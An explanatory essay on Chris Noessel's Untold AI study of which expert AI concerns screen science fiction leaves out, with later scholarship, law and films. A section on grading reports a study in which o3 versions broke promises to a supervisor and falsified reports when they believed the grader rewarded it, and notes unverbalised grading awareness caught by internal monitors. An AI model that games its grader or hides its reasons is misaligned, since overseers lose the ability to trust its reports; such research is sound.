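# Untold AI: the AI safety and governance concerns Chris Noessel found missing from screen science fiction

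## How did Noessel work out what fiction leaves out?

*Untold AI* (2018) is a series of blog posts in which the interaction designer Chris Noessel compared science fiction on screen with experts' demands for what society should do about artificial intelligence (AI). He collected about 120 films and television shows that feature AI, dating from 1927 to 2018, and nine documents that set out those demands. He then looked for demands that none of the films or shows illustrated, and called them "Untold AI". Noessel presented the study again to a media, arts and design conference in *Untold AI video* (2020).

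Noessel has worked in interaction design for more than 30 years, according to *Chris Noessel*, a short biography from Rosenfeld Media, one of his publishers. He co-wrote *Make It So* (2012), on what designers can learn from science fiction, and he keeps the blog *Sci-fi Interfaces*, where the Untold AI series appeared. He worked at IBM when he wrote the series, but the blog was a hobby.

### The workshop at Juvet

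The question came out of a retreat in Norway in September 2017. Andy Budd, a founder of the design agency Clearleft, took a group to the Juvet Landscape Hotel for three days. In *Norwegian A.I. Retreat*, Budd (2017) describes them as tired friends and colleagues who needed something to focus on. AI seemed the obvious choice because the makers of *Ex Machina*, a film about a robot that tricks its way out of captivity, had filmed at the hotel. Most of the participants on Clearleft's list were designers, but it also included a novelist, a "cyborg anthropologist" and a computer scientist who specialised in AI. The organisers conceded that such a small group would approach the subject from a particular angle.

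Participants proposed their own sessions. Noessel's was called "AI Narratives" and was about which AI stories people are not telling but should be. Eight people joined. They used red sticky notes to list every AI they could think of from screen science fiction, then grouped the notes by theme. Noessel started a second set on yellow notes, listing dire warnings from the AI community. The group doubled the length of the session but still ran out of time to compare the two sets.

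The retreat as a whole also produced a document called the Juvet Agenda. Big Medium's *The Juvet Agenda* (2017), an account by one of the 20 attendees, describes it as a set of questions more than answers, written from a humanist rather than an engineering viewpoint. The Digital Life's podcast episode *AI and the Juvet Agenda* lists its four themes: who holds power over AI, whether systems are fair and open about what they are, how the technology affects the well-being of people and societies, and what to do about these issues. Noessel was one of the agenda's main contributors, which later made it awkward for him to decide whether to count it among his expert documents.

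Noessel continued the work alone after the retreat. In the opening post of *Untold AI*, from April 2018, he divides AI into three classes because, he argues, each needs its own strategy and therefore its own stories.

- **Narrow AI** works in one domain and cannot carry what it learns into another. Noessel's real examples are robot vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars, and one of his fictional ones is Karen, the assistant in *Spider-Man: Homecoming*. He thought this class gets safer as it gets more intelligent, though people can misuse it.
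- **General AI** thinks roughly as a person does and adapts readily to new domains. HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the replicants in *Blade Runner* belong here. Noessel regarded it as speculative in 2018, and expected it to become more dangerous as it got smarter.
- **Super AI** is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Noessel doubted that screen fiction had ever properly shown one, because human characters keep outwitting the candidates. The defence computer that takes control of humanity in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) comes close.

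These are loose working definitions, and they do little in the comparison itself, which sorts stories by what they imply about AI.

### From shows to takeaways

Noessel began his survey with the shows from the sticky notes. He added those on a Wikipedia list of AI in film, then a few more that IMDb users had tagged with AI as a keyword. He set no formal test for what counts as AI. He left out the automatic doors in *Star Trek* because their benefits are mundane and their risks close to nil. He also left out the Fembots of *Austin Powers*, because in a comedy it is hard to tell what belongs to the joke and what belongs to the fictional world, but he kept other comedies, including *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and an episode of *Rick and Morty*. The printed list has 119 titles, and a later post gives the total as 120.

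Each entry covers a whole story rather than an individual AI character. *Avengers: Age of Ultron* has several AIs, some murderous and some helpful, and Noessel argued that the lesson for an audience lies in the contrast. He admitted to cheating a little with long-running television. A series such as *Doctor Who* gets one entry, for which he considered only the Daleks, say, rather than decades of episodes.

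He then asked what each show implies people should do about AI right now, and called the answers "takeaways". He tagged each show with its takeaways, adding new ones to his list as needed. A show could have several, which the sticky notes at Juvet had not allowed. He based the takeaways on what an audience might reasonably infer, not on what the writer intended. *Demon Seed*, for instance, gives viewers no sign that its malevolent computer is unusual, so he tagged it with "AI will be evil". He dropped one of the Juvet themes, AIs that "used to be human", because he could not see what it implied people should do.

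Noessel ended up with 35 takeaways. The most common was "AI will be useful servants", followed by "Evil will use AI for evil" and "AI will seek to subjugate us". His question was about what to do, but nearly all of the answers are predictions about what AI will be like, which mattered when he matched them with demands.

Noessel acknowledged weaknesses in his method. *Untold AI* describes the tagging as "much more of a craft than a science". Every title has the same weight, so all of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* counts for as much as one *Avengers* film, while a franchise gets an entry for each sequel (the *Terminator* series has five entries). The post on countries in *Untold AI* adds that his sources probably favour English-language work. American companies were involved in 103 of the 120 shows, while India was involved in four, even though it makes far more films than the United States.

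The equal weighting affects the ranking of takeaways but not which expert demands count as untold, because a demand counts as told if even one relevant takeaway appears anywhere in the survey. Gaps in coverage are more serious. A single overlooked film, perhaps a Japanese or Nigerian one or an obscure one, could in principle remove a demand from the untold list.

### From nine manifestos to one list

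For the expert side Noessel looked for what he called "manifestos", documents by groups or authors who think about AI on a large scale. He used nine:

- the 2008–09 study by the presidential panel on long-term AI futures of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers;
- the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California;
- a page on the benefits of AI from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies;
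- the same institute's open letter on AI, with its list of research priorities;
- *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on how criminals and hostile states might exploit the technology;
- the mission statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI;
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, a body that large technology companies founded;
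- *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom;
- *Smarter Than Us*, a short book by the researcher Stuart Armstrong.

Noessel presents these nine sources as the voice of computer science, which overstates how representative they are. Three of them come from the Future of Life Institute, counting the one from the Asilomar conference, which it organised. Several of the others share its interest in very advanced AI. If more of the sources had come from labour economists, civil-rights lawyers or hospital regulators, they would have contained different demands and led to a different untold list.

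Noessel had to condense the documents to compare them with films. He noted each demand, or "imperative", and checked the other manifestos for similar ones. *Untold AI* calls this "lossy compression" and says that it rests on his own interpretation. The consolidated list has 48 lines, counting sub-items such as liability law separately. It ranges from "We must fund AI research" to "We must avoid mind crimes", which means inflicting suffering on simulated minds.

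### How a robot uprising became a story about alignment

Noessel made some exceptions before he linked the lists. He dismissed takeaways that the Future of Life Institute had already labelled as myths, so the institute influenced both sides of the comparison. He also gave a "pass" to two takeaways and two imperatives because he did not much mind whether they had a match. The two imperatives were the demand to create only beneficial intelligence and the demand for good design tools. Both still appear in the final lists, the first as seen in fiction and the second as absent.

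He then tagged each remaining takeaway with any related imperatives. For example, he tied "AI will seek to subjugate us" to two: that AI must be "valid", which he explains as not doing what people do not want it to do, and that "AGI's goals must be aligned with ours". AGI is artificial general intelligence, which he also calls general AI. Presumably, he reasoned that a machine that sets out to rule people has goals they do not share, so a film about one shows what could happen if AGI's goals are not aligned with ours.

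Under this method, any robot uprising counts as a story about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend and value. A film qualifies even if nobody in it explains how the machine came by its goals. Noessel's tables therefore list alignment as a subject that fiction already covers. They also list the concentration of power, since he counts "We must prevent intelligence monopolies by any one group" as seen. He complains that fiction tells plenty of such stories but "it's just missing the important details". The helpful robots are good because somebody programmed them that way, and the villains are often bad for no reason or a silly one.

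What ends up untold depends largely on how broadly imperatives are linked to stories. A sweeping imperative such as "We must ensure human welfare" can match almost any story in which an AI hurts somebody, while a specific one, such as a person's right to have a human review an AI's decision, needs a story on that subject. Imperatives about how people should organise research are the hardest to match, because takeaways of the form "AI will do such and such" are almost never about funding or cooperation between laboratories.

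Noessel also drew some links more broadly than others. He lists "AI must be secure", meaning inaccessible to malefactors, as untold, even though "Evil will use AI for evil" is the second most common takeaway in the survey. Some strictness about linking the two is reasonable, because a villain who owns an AI from the start has not breached its security. But when Noessel later ranked the shows that keep closest to the science, his top ten included *Psycho-Pass: The Movie*, whose plot he described as being about a crime-suppression system that someone had hacked to spare corrupt officials. If a story about an uprising counts as being about alignment, that film surely counts as being about security.

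### The count, and a recount

In June 2018 Noessel announced that he had found 27 untold imperatives and matched 22 others to something in the survey. He sorted them into five groups. Counting every line he printed under each heading gives slightly different totals.

| Group | Seen in the survey | Untold |
|---|---|---|
| Build the right AI | 11 | 7 |
| Build the AI right (people, methods and tools) | 2 | 7 |
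| Manage the risks | 9 | 7 |
| Monitor AIs | 1 | 1 |
| Encourage an accurate cultural narrative | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **23** | **26** |

Both versions add up to 49, one more than the 48 lines of the original list, because "We must create effective public policy" heads sub-items in both columns. Noessel found stories about autonomous weapons and privacy, but none about liability, humanitarian law or criminal justice. Even allowing for this duplicate, one imperative is in the wrong column.

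A likely candidate is "We must develop inductive goals and models", the demand for AI that can infer causes from a few related facts instead of following fixed rules. Noessel lists it among the imperatives seen in fiction, but a few paragraphs later he gives inductive goals and models as an example of what fiction does not show. Moving it to the missing imperatives would restore his totals exactly, though that may be coincidence. The case is less clear because, in his ranking of shows, he praises the television series *Person of Interest* for illustrating "strong induction".

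A plainer inconsistency runs in the other direction. The untold list includes "We must research and build ASIs that balance each other" (an ASI is an artificial superintelligence), but the survey contains a takeaway with nearly the same wording, "Multiple AIs balance each other such that none is an overwhelming threat". It ranks 24th of the 35 by frequency, and Noessel credits *Colossus* with showing it, at least for a while. He does not list it among the takeaways he could match with nothing, so he must have linked it to some other imperative. One could defend the choice by saying that the manifestos want people to build rival AIs on purpose, whereas in *Colossus* it just happens. Noessel does not make that argument, and he did not require deliberate design when he counted uprisings as stories about alignment.

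Noessel says that twelve takeaways have no match, but he lists only eleven. The twelfth may be "AI will be useful servants", one of the two takeaways he had excused.

Whether the right figure is 25 or 27, about half of the expert demands had no counterpart on screen, and the gaps were widest in the groups on methods and on cultural narrative. The exact number should not be relied on, though. Researchers usually check whether a coding scheme gives stable results by having a second person repeat the work, but no one else tagged the same shows or drew the same links. Instead, Noessel invited corrections from readers and kept the spreadsheet open to additions.

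The number of untold imperatives soon rose, reaching 29 on the poster that *Untold AI* presented in July 2018. By then Noessel had added two more manifestos, the Juvet Agenda and Google's AI Principles, which Google had published that June. He had first left out the Juvet Agenda because he had helped to write it and wanted the analysis to be more objective. When he included it, with a disclosure, it had more connections than any other manifesto. This is not very surprising, since it came from the same three days as the first groupings of shows. It also led him to add a paired takeaway and imperative on the idea that AI will enable or require new models of governance. He found a fair number of films for that pair, so it does not explain the rise in the untold total.

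### Asking scholars instead

Another way to find missing stories is to ask people who study the subject. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics online in the summer of 2020. The academics worked in fields including computing, literature, education and AI ethics. The researchers asked them which stories about AI are common, how far those stories differ from reality, who tells them and which stories are missing. They then coded the transcripts by theme.

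The interviewees described the familiar stories as polarised. AI either solves everything or threatens everyone, and *The Terminator* was the example they reached for most often. The missing stories they named fell into nine areas:

- culture, art and creativity, which more than half of them raised;
- science and education;
- practical, everyday uses;
- relationships and community;
- the environment;
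- health;
- social justice;
- spirituality;
- economics and policy.

One interviewee said many of these would be "boring stories" about farms, postal sorting and supply chains, but still thought they were missing.

The scholars' concerns overlap with Noessel's list mainly on fairness and participation. His untold imperatives include equitable benefits for everyone and a wider range of people involved in building AI. The scholars kept returning to who is included when a company says that "we" want a technology, and they wanted stories that deal with economic policy. They also agree on a smaller point outside his tables. When Noessel explained his choice of shows, he wrote that he would love to see fiction about the everyday benefits of narrow AI, such as an IBM system for spotting tumours in X-rays. Chubb and colleagues offer almost the same example as a possible new story about health.

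Most of the scholars' list, however, does not appear in Noessel's. They mainly asked for stories about the benefits of AI, in music, care for the elderly or the climate. Noessel's manifestos are mostly about what could go wrong and how to prevent it. He covers the benefits with one broad imperative, that AI should help humanity solve problems it cannot solve alone, which he marks as already seen on screen. Noessel also took superintelligence seriously and wanted fiction to handle it better. Nearly all the interviewees thought it belonged more to fiction than to reality and distracted from present problems, though that was their view in 2020, before the AI systems people now use every day.

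Noessel counts "AI must be free from bias" as matched, but in almost every interview the scholars called for more stories that explain bias. His loose links may explain the disagreement, since any show that touches on bias would count as a match, even one that would not satisfy a sociologist.

Chubb and colleagues point out that their interviews studied what experts believe about the stories in circulation, not the stories themselves, and that academics may have a skewed view of what is missing. Unlike Noessel, they did not check claims about what is missing against a list of films. They also covered journalism and corporate marketing as well as fiction, which may explain why their findings on work differ from his. The interviewees mentioned job losses among the stories the public already hears, though less often than robots or superintelligence, while Noessel lists the management of disrupted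 labour markets as untold. News reports about machines taking jobs are common, but he found no film or series about what a government should do next.

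## Which requirements for AI systems and their design are missing?

Noessel's first two groups of imperatives have confusingly similar names. "We should build the right AI" covers the system and what it must be able to do, while "We should build the AI right" covers the people, methods and tools that produce it. The two groups contain 14 of the 26 lines he printed as untold.

His reasons for the first group depend on how capable the AI is. He argues that carelessly made narrow AI could become a tool for exploiting the systems the world depends on. General AI may develop into a super AI that nobody can control, so people have to align it with human welfare before that happens. As a hedge, he also wanted several super AIs that balance one another, the demand that fits poorly with his own notes on *Colossus*. His reason for the second group is that if the wrong people build an AI, or its builders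 use the wrong tools, they will get something important wrong.

### Good and evil robots with no history

Besides alignment, Noessel counts other well-known safety demands in the first group as matched. AI must be "verified", the counterpart of "valid", meaning that it does what people want, and "controllable", meaning that people can correct or unplug it without retaliation. His comments on *The Terminator* show how a film can match such demands. He points out that people would have been safer if somebody could have shut down Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity, or if human welfare had been a permanent part of its goals.

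Noessel says the stories don't explain how their machines came to be good or bad. BB-8, a droid in the recent *Star Wars* films, is loyal and helpful, but the films don't say why. He half-jokingly offers one exception, a scene in *The Phantom Menace* in which Queen Amidala formally thanks the droid R2-D2, which might mean that droids learn from rewards. Some villains are evil from the start, and others have human motives such as revenge. In *Untold AI* he is harshest about stories in which an AI learns to value life because people are so lovable, such as *Chappie*. He argues that designers would have to build such values in from the beginning and could not rely on a hostile machine to learn them by watching us.

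Noessel's complaint fits BB-8 and describes the usual pattern on screen, but some shows in the survey do give a reason, and he admired them. In "Autofac", an episode of *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams*, a corporate AI keeps maximising sales after an apocalypse, whatever this does to the survivors. Noessel credits the episode with showing "perverse instantiation", in which a machine achieves the goal its makers gave it in a way they never wanted. He says the same of *Person of Interest*, in which a carefully constrained surveillance AI faces an unconstrained rival. He thought that series came closer than anything else in the survey to showing how people build an AI, though only in flashbacks. His list of takeaways also includes "AI will interpret instructions in surprising ways".

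### What a model learns from being graded

In stories like "Autofac", somebody chooses a bad goal and the machine carries it out. The developers of current AI systems may not know what goal their training has produced. Much of a model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the right things, the model behaves the same way in both cases, so nobody can tell which it has learned by watching it.

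*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers used training rather than putting these claims in the prompt because a capable model may suspect a test.

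Both copies then got a programming task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can finish only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
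|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested the models on trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and even a fictional EU law, while their preferences among those three changed much less. The increase was weaker in some programming tests than in others, and the researchers do not know why. These versions had no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that the public used.

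BB-8 might be helpful because he cares about his friends, or because helpful droids scored well at the factory. The audience could not tell which until he believed someone was scoring him differently. A writer could build a good plot on that moment, and it is the kind of detail Noessel wanted from fiction.

### The missing system requirements

Apart from the rival super AIs, the first group contains six untold requirements: security, reliability, human-like learning, stated confidence, explainability and accountability. Most of them matter as much for narrow AI as for general AI. For example, somebody could break into a program that scores loan applications, or the program could turn people down for reasons nobody can discover.

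The Asilomar AI Principles, reproduced in a resolution on the legislation archive LegiScan, mention security together with reliability. One of the research questions they list is how to make AI systems do what people want "without malfunctioning or getting hacked".

Reliability differs from alignment, because a machine with the right goals can still make mistakes. Noessel says science fiction omits this concern because all the AI on screen is reliable, so audiences never see the harm that unreliable AI does. This is an overstatement. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which he ranked near the top for sticking to the science, HAL predicts the failure of an antenna component that has nothing wrong with it, and mission control concludes that the computer has made a mistake. The error is easy to forget because HAL starts killing the crew soon afterwards.

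Noessel does not define human-like learning, so it is harder to say what it would involve. Presumably it means learning from experience and a few examples, as a child does. The takeaway "AI will need help learning" in his survey seems to match it. He does not list that takeaway among those that match no imperative, so he probably linked it to a different one.

The other three requirements are easiest to understand using a courtroom as an example. Noessel names "judicial cases and system failures" as situations where AI especially needs to explain itself, and he notes that no show in the survey depicts a human court overturning an AI judge's verdict.

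Suppose an AI judge convicts a man of robbery based on camera footage, his phone's location and a witness statement. If it outputs only the word "guilty", nobody can tell whether the case was nearly certain or very close. If it also stated its confidence, the court could send every verdict below, say, 99% to a human judge. Noessel's own example is an AI that advises somebody to go back to university for a doctorate but is only 16% sure. The stated confidence has to be accurate, and even then some verdicts will be wrong. Of 100 defendants whom a well-calibrated system rates as 92% likely to be guilty, about eight will be innocent.

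The man's lawyer cannot tell from the confidence what the verdict rests on. An explanation might show that the AI relied mostly on matching the man's face to the footage. The lawyer could then check the camera and discover that its clock was an hour slow, and that the man was at work during the robbery. Two Asilomar principles in LegiScan's text cover this. The failure transparency principle reads, "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." Under the judicial transparency principle, any autonomous system involved in a court's decisions should provide a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit.

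Noessel's imperative on accountability would give anyone subject to an AI decision the right to object and to ask for human review. It goes further than the Asilomar principle, which allows an authority to audit the explanation but does not give the accused a right to demand an audit. The man in the example needs a right of appeal as well as an explanation, because knowing exactly why he was wrongly imprisoned would not get the verdict changed. Without the explanation, his lawyer might never think of checking the clock.

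UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a simulated trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acted as the jury. They discussed the case with one another and unanimously acquitted a Black teenager of robbery. In the real case behind the simulation, a human judge had found the defendant guilty. The disagreement is a good reason for a review, but it does not show who was right. To decide that, a reviewer would need to know the reasons for each verdict.

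### Explanations and appeals in 2026

Jo Lindsay Walton's *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) gives three reasons, taken from the theorist Jenna Burrell, why AI systems can be hard to understand: companies and states keep their systems secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to follow them, and machine learning produces models that are hard to interpret. A court can order a company to disclose its system, and a lawyer can hire an expert, but the third problem needs research, because what a model has learned is stored as a very large set of numbers that do not translate easily into rules.

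Current models often write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which resembles the explanation demanded in the manifestos but is not dependable. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them, and that its written reasoning often does not match what it finally does. They also cite a finding by the AI company Anthropic about its model Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that it was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. An AI judge might therefore write a persuasive opinion that leaves out what decided the case. Monitoring a model's internal activity can catch some of these omissions, but it is still far from giving a defendant a usable explanation.

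European law has moved closer to the recommendations in Noessel's manifestos. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits them on the basis of a contract or a person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. A separate directive covers the police and criminal courts. The AI Act of 2024 adds a right to a clear explanation of the role that a high-risk AI system played in such a decision. The Act classes AI that helps judges interpret facts and apply the law as high-risk, and its preamble states that the final decision must remain a human one. However, the Act takes effect in stages, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying its main requirements for high-risk systems.

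American courts have also been cautious, but less uniformly, according to Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025). They attribute this to early experience with risk-assessment tools, an emphasis on due process and judges' autonomy, and the decentralised US court system.

### An AI judge on screen

The film *Mercy*, released in January 2026, is close to the story that Noessel could not find. An AI judge called Maddox tries a Los Angeles detective, Chris Raven, for the murder of his wife. Bahr, who reviewed the film for the Associated Press, explains that the court presumes guilt and has no lawyers or juries. Raven gets 90 minutes to prove his innocence, using everybody's digital records. Loud and Clear Reviews' *Mercy (2026) Movie Review* points out that there are no appeals. The court displays a "guilt meter", and The Hoya's *Mercy is guilty of being a very bad movie* notes that Raven has to get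 it down to 92% to avoid execution.

There is now at least one film in which an AI states its confidence and a man's life depends on the number. The number does not seem trustworthy. *The Logic of Guilt* (2026), Auralcrave's analysis of the ending, notes that the meter barely falls while the evidence against another man builds up.

*Mercy* also deals with accountability, mostly by showing a court that has none. Noessel counted robot uprisings as stories about alignment, so it would be consistent to count this film as a story about the right to human review. The plot supplies a good argument for that right. According to Auralcrave, the first person Maddox convicted turns out to have been innocent, and a detective had destroyed the phone that would have cleared him. An explanation of the verdict might well have looked sound, because the fault lay in the evidence. Correcting the verdict would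 have required an appeal that could hear new evidence.

The film does less for explainability, and it repeats the weakness that Noessel complained about. It doesn't settle why Maddox behaves as it does, so Auralcrave proposes a theory that the makers programmed the judge to convict people as a deterrent. Maddox then begins to show empathy, bends the rules to help Raven and dismisses the case without a human court overturning anything. An AI that comes to care about people after spending time with one is very nearly the takeaway that Noessel called the worst of all. *Mercy* could reasonably take confidence and accountability off the untold list, but it explains why an AI is good or bad no better than the older films do.

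### The people and tools behind the system

Screen science fiction covers the second group less well. The only imperatives it covers there are to study the psychology of AI, including the unease people feel at almost-human machines, and to learn from mature fields that already handle technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Noessel thinks the gap exists mainly because slow, repetitive work is hard to film.

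Noessel shortened some of the untold imperatives so much that they sound duller than they are, such as "We must fund AI research." In LegiScan's text of the Asilomar principles, investment in AI should come with funding for research on how to make it beneficial, including difficult questions in law, ethics and economics. His call for cooperation and discussion among researchers similarly leaves out the principles' concern that competing teams will cut corners on safety. It is easy enough to imagine a film about two rival laboratories that skip their tests to be first.

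Two more of the manifestos' imperatives are to involve a wider range of affected people and experts, and to have a broad discussion of machine ethics. Another is to encourage innovation, which could easily conflict with the demands for caution elsewhere on the list. Noessel did not expect to see effective design tools on screen. The closest example he could think of was Tony Stark, the inventor in the *Iron Man* films, who he felt barely qualified.

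The last is "golden-mean world-model precision", which Noessel doesn't define. A golden mean is a midpoint between two extremes, and a world model is an AI's internal picture of how things work, so he may mean that this picture should be neither too crude nor too detailed, though this is a guess. It is hard to say what a film about this would look like.

### Stories in print

Walton's essay, which concentrates on short fiction from about the last decade, suggests that the imperatives untold on screen are mostly missing from written science fiction too. Written science fiction has been "curiously slow" to take up machine learning, and is still more often about whether machines can feel, love or rebel. Even a novel that raises the right subject may miss the point. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), a scientist wants to open up the "black box" of a robot's mind. But the robot Klara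 narrates the book and explains herself perfectly well, so Walton argues that she is opaque only in the way a person is.

Walton also discusses stories that fill some of the gaps Noessel found, although the essay does not mention his list. In Peter Watts's "Malak" (2010), an autonomous weapon turns on its own commanders without hatred or self-awareness. Stephen Oram's "Poisoning Prejudice" (2023) shows a security problem that doesn't require a break-in: a man keeps uploading pictures of petty crime so that the police will devote more resources to his area. Ken Liu's "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) includes machines that take shortcuts instead of pursuing the real goal, and people who never ask whether an AI should be doing the job. The AI in Brian K. Hudson's "Virtually Cherokee" (2023) learned in Cherokee through interactive storytelling, so the story touches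 on human-like learning and who gets to build AI.

In Dilman Dila's "Yat Madit" (2020), contrary to the manifestos, a character trusts an AI because it uses a language nobody can understand, so humans can't manipulate it. Noessel's list includes both security and explainability as requirements, but doesn't mention that one might come at the expense of the other.

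## Which economic, legal and oversight concerns are missing?

Noessel's third group of imperatives covers managing the risks of AI, and his fourth covers monitoring AI systems in use. Together they contain eight of the 26 lines he listed as untold. He includes the third group because the risks can grow with a system's power, so people should identify and test for them before they cause harm.

Noessel gives two reasons for monitoring AI. First, he thinks a deterministic AI, one in which the same input always produces the same output, isn't worth the name, so real AI will be somewhat unpredictable and may drift away from human welfare. Second, he says this unpredictability gives dishonest providers room to build in their own interests. But providers don't really need unpredictability for that. A travel assistant that always recommends the hotels paying its maker the highest commission is predictable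 to the maker, but its customers can't tell what it is doing. Fiction has good examples of hidden interests, such as *RoboCop*, a film in the survey in which a company secretly programs its police cyborg so that he cannot arrest its senior executives.

Noessel's verdicts on the two groups often split a subject down the middle.

| Subject | Seen in the survey | Untold |
|---|---|---|
| Power and money | Preventing intelligence monopolies; reining in "ultracapitalist" AI; preventing economic persuasion of people by AI | Managing disrupted labour markets; equitable benefits for everyone |
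| Law | Banning autonomous weapons; privacy law | Liability law; humanitarian law; fair criminal justice |
| Danger | Managing risk and reward; preventing malicious AI and watching for it; avoiding mind crimes | Methods to evaluate risk; new metrics for AI's effects and capabilities |

One of these splits is odd because *Untold AI* originally lists reining in ultracapitalist AI as a sub-item of the imperative to ensure equitable benefits, yet Noessel later marks the sub-item as seen and the main item as missing. Perhaps he reasoned that a story about a greedy corporate machine, such as "Autofac", shows what to avoid but doesn't show anyone sharing the gains. If so, he was stricter here than with alignment, where showing a machine with bad goals was enough to count as seen.

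### Who controls the drones

Noessel counts intelligence monopolies as a subject that fiction covers, presumably partly because "Who controls the drones has the power" ranks 13th among the 35 takeaways in *Untold AI*. His example is *Psycho-Pass: The Movie*, in which the people who control the crime-suppression system also control the drones, which gives them control of everything else.

The takeaway is true, but a story that stops there leaves out most of what a citizen would want to know. If a general commands ten thousand armed drones, the audience learns that he is in charge, but not how he got the drones, who supplies the spare parts, whether a court could order him to give them up, or whether anyone would enforce the order. The obvious remedy is for a better person to seize the drones, which leaves the next general free to do the same. Under the Asilomar principle on "non-subversion",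 which addresses this gap, the power that comes with controlling advanced AI should improve "the social and civic processes on which the health of society depends".

*Psycho-Pass* goes a step further, because its heroine persuades the country's android leader to resign and make way for free elections. An election chooses a government, but somebody still has to decide who may reprogram the system and detect any secret reprogramming.

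Noessel came closer to this subject with a line he added for his poster, that AI will enable or require new models of governance. It counted as matched because he listed it as both a takeaway and an imperative, so any film he tagged with the takeaway would match the imperative almost by definition. The line is also a prediction, so a film can match it without showing good governance. A computer that makes itself dictator, as in *Colossus*, is a new model of governance. Noessel doesn't discuss whether any of the matching films shows an institution that people might want to copy.

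The same procedure could have removed other items from the untold list. Noessel never created a takeaway such as "AI will take people's jobs", so the demand to manage labour markets had no obvious match.

### Two dramas about owners

*Mountainhead*, a 2025 HBO satire written and directed by Jesse Armstrong, supplies some of the missing detail about power. Four rich friends spend a weekend at a Utah mansion while AI-generated disinformation causes chaos around the world. The disinformation spreads through Traam, a social network owned by one of them, Ven. He could withdraw the new features responsible, but refuses even when the US president calls him. He would rather buy a fact-checking AI from his friend Jeff, who doesn't want to sell because his company gains value as the chaos worsens.

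Ven is powerful because he owns a network that the world already uses and no one can make him change it. Nobody in the house commands any drones. The other three try to kill Jeff for his company, and he saves himself by signing it over. The film shows how ownership and incentives produce this kind of power much better than the usual villain story does, but it offers little on how a society might take the power back. Jeff plans to cooperate with the government on safety measures, but he confides in Randall, a Traam investor with incurable cancer. Randall betrays Jeff because he hopes Ven's technology will keep him alive.

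Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, due in American cinemas at Christmas 2026, dramatises the history of OpenAI. According to The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins*, chief executive Sam Altman pushes the company to put growth ahead of its founding ideals, so Ilya Sutskever, the scientist at the centre of the film, must decide whether to stand up to him.

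In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A story that equates control with who holds the drones would have left the board in charge. *Artificial*, the film about these events, is a biographical drama, so it wouldn't have qualified for Noessel's survey, and The A.V. Club's reviewer found that the human drama comes before the science. Still, a film about whether directors can restrain a company is closer to the manifestos' concerns than another film about a robot army would be.

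Corporate power may also have affected the film's own distribution. Amazon, which has a partnership with OpenAI, dropped it in the summer of 2026, and another distributor, Neon, picked it up. The reviewer suspects that the film's unflattering portrait of Altman caused some discomfort at Amazon, which is plausible but unproven.

### Work and the proceeds

Managing labour markets means helping people who lose their work to AI or never find any, such as by retraining them or supporting their incomes. Equitable benefits are a separate concern. Under the Asilomar principles of shared benefit and shared prosperity, AI "should benefit and empower as many people as possible", and everyone should gain from the wealth it creates. A country could keep all its citizens employed on low wages and still fail to share the benefits of AI, because a few shareholders took the profits.

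Recent American figures may show what the first problem looks like. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs, and treats AI as a possible cause.

The evidence is mixed, however. In *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, Irwin (2026) reports that the share of American jobs that were unfilled rose to 4.6% in October, the highest since May 2024. Finance and professional services, among the fields most exposed to AI, led the increase. But the hiring rate stayed flat.

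None of Noessel's 35 takeaways mentions unemployment or inequality, but several films in his survey deal with them. The hero of *Real Steel* is a former boxer whose career ended when robots took over the sport. Noessel describes the robot in *Metropolis* as a tool the rich use against the poor, and ranks the film among the ten that stay closest to the science.

*Metropolis* is a better example of inequality than of lost jobs. Its workers live underground and wear themselves out tending the machines that keep the city's owners comfortable. The robot impersonates Maria, a woman they trust, and incites them to riot, but it doesn't take their jobs. At the end the owner of the city shakes hands with the workers' foreman, and the closing motto calls for the heart to mediate between head and hands. Nobody mentions wages, hours or who will own the machines.

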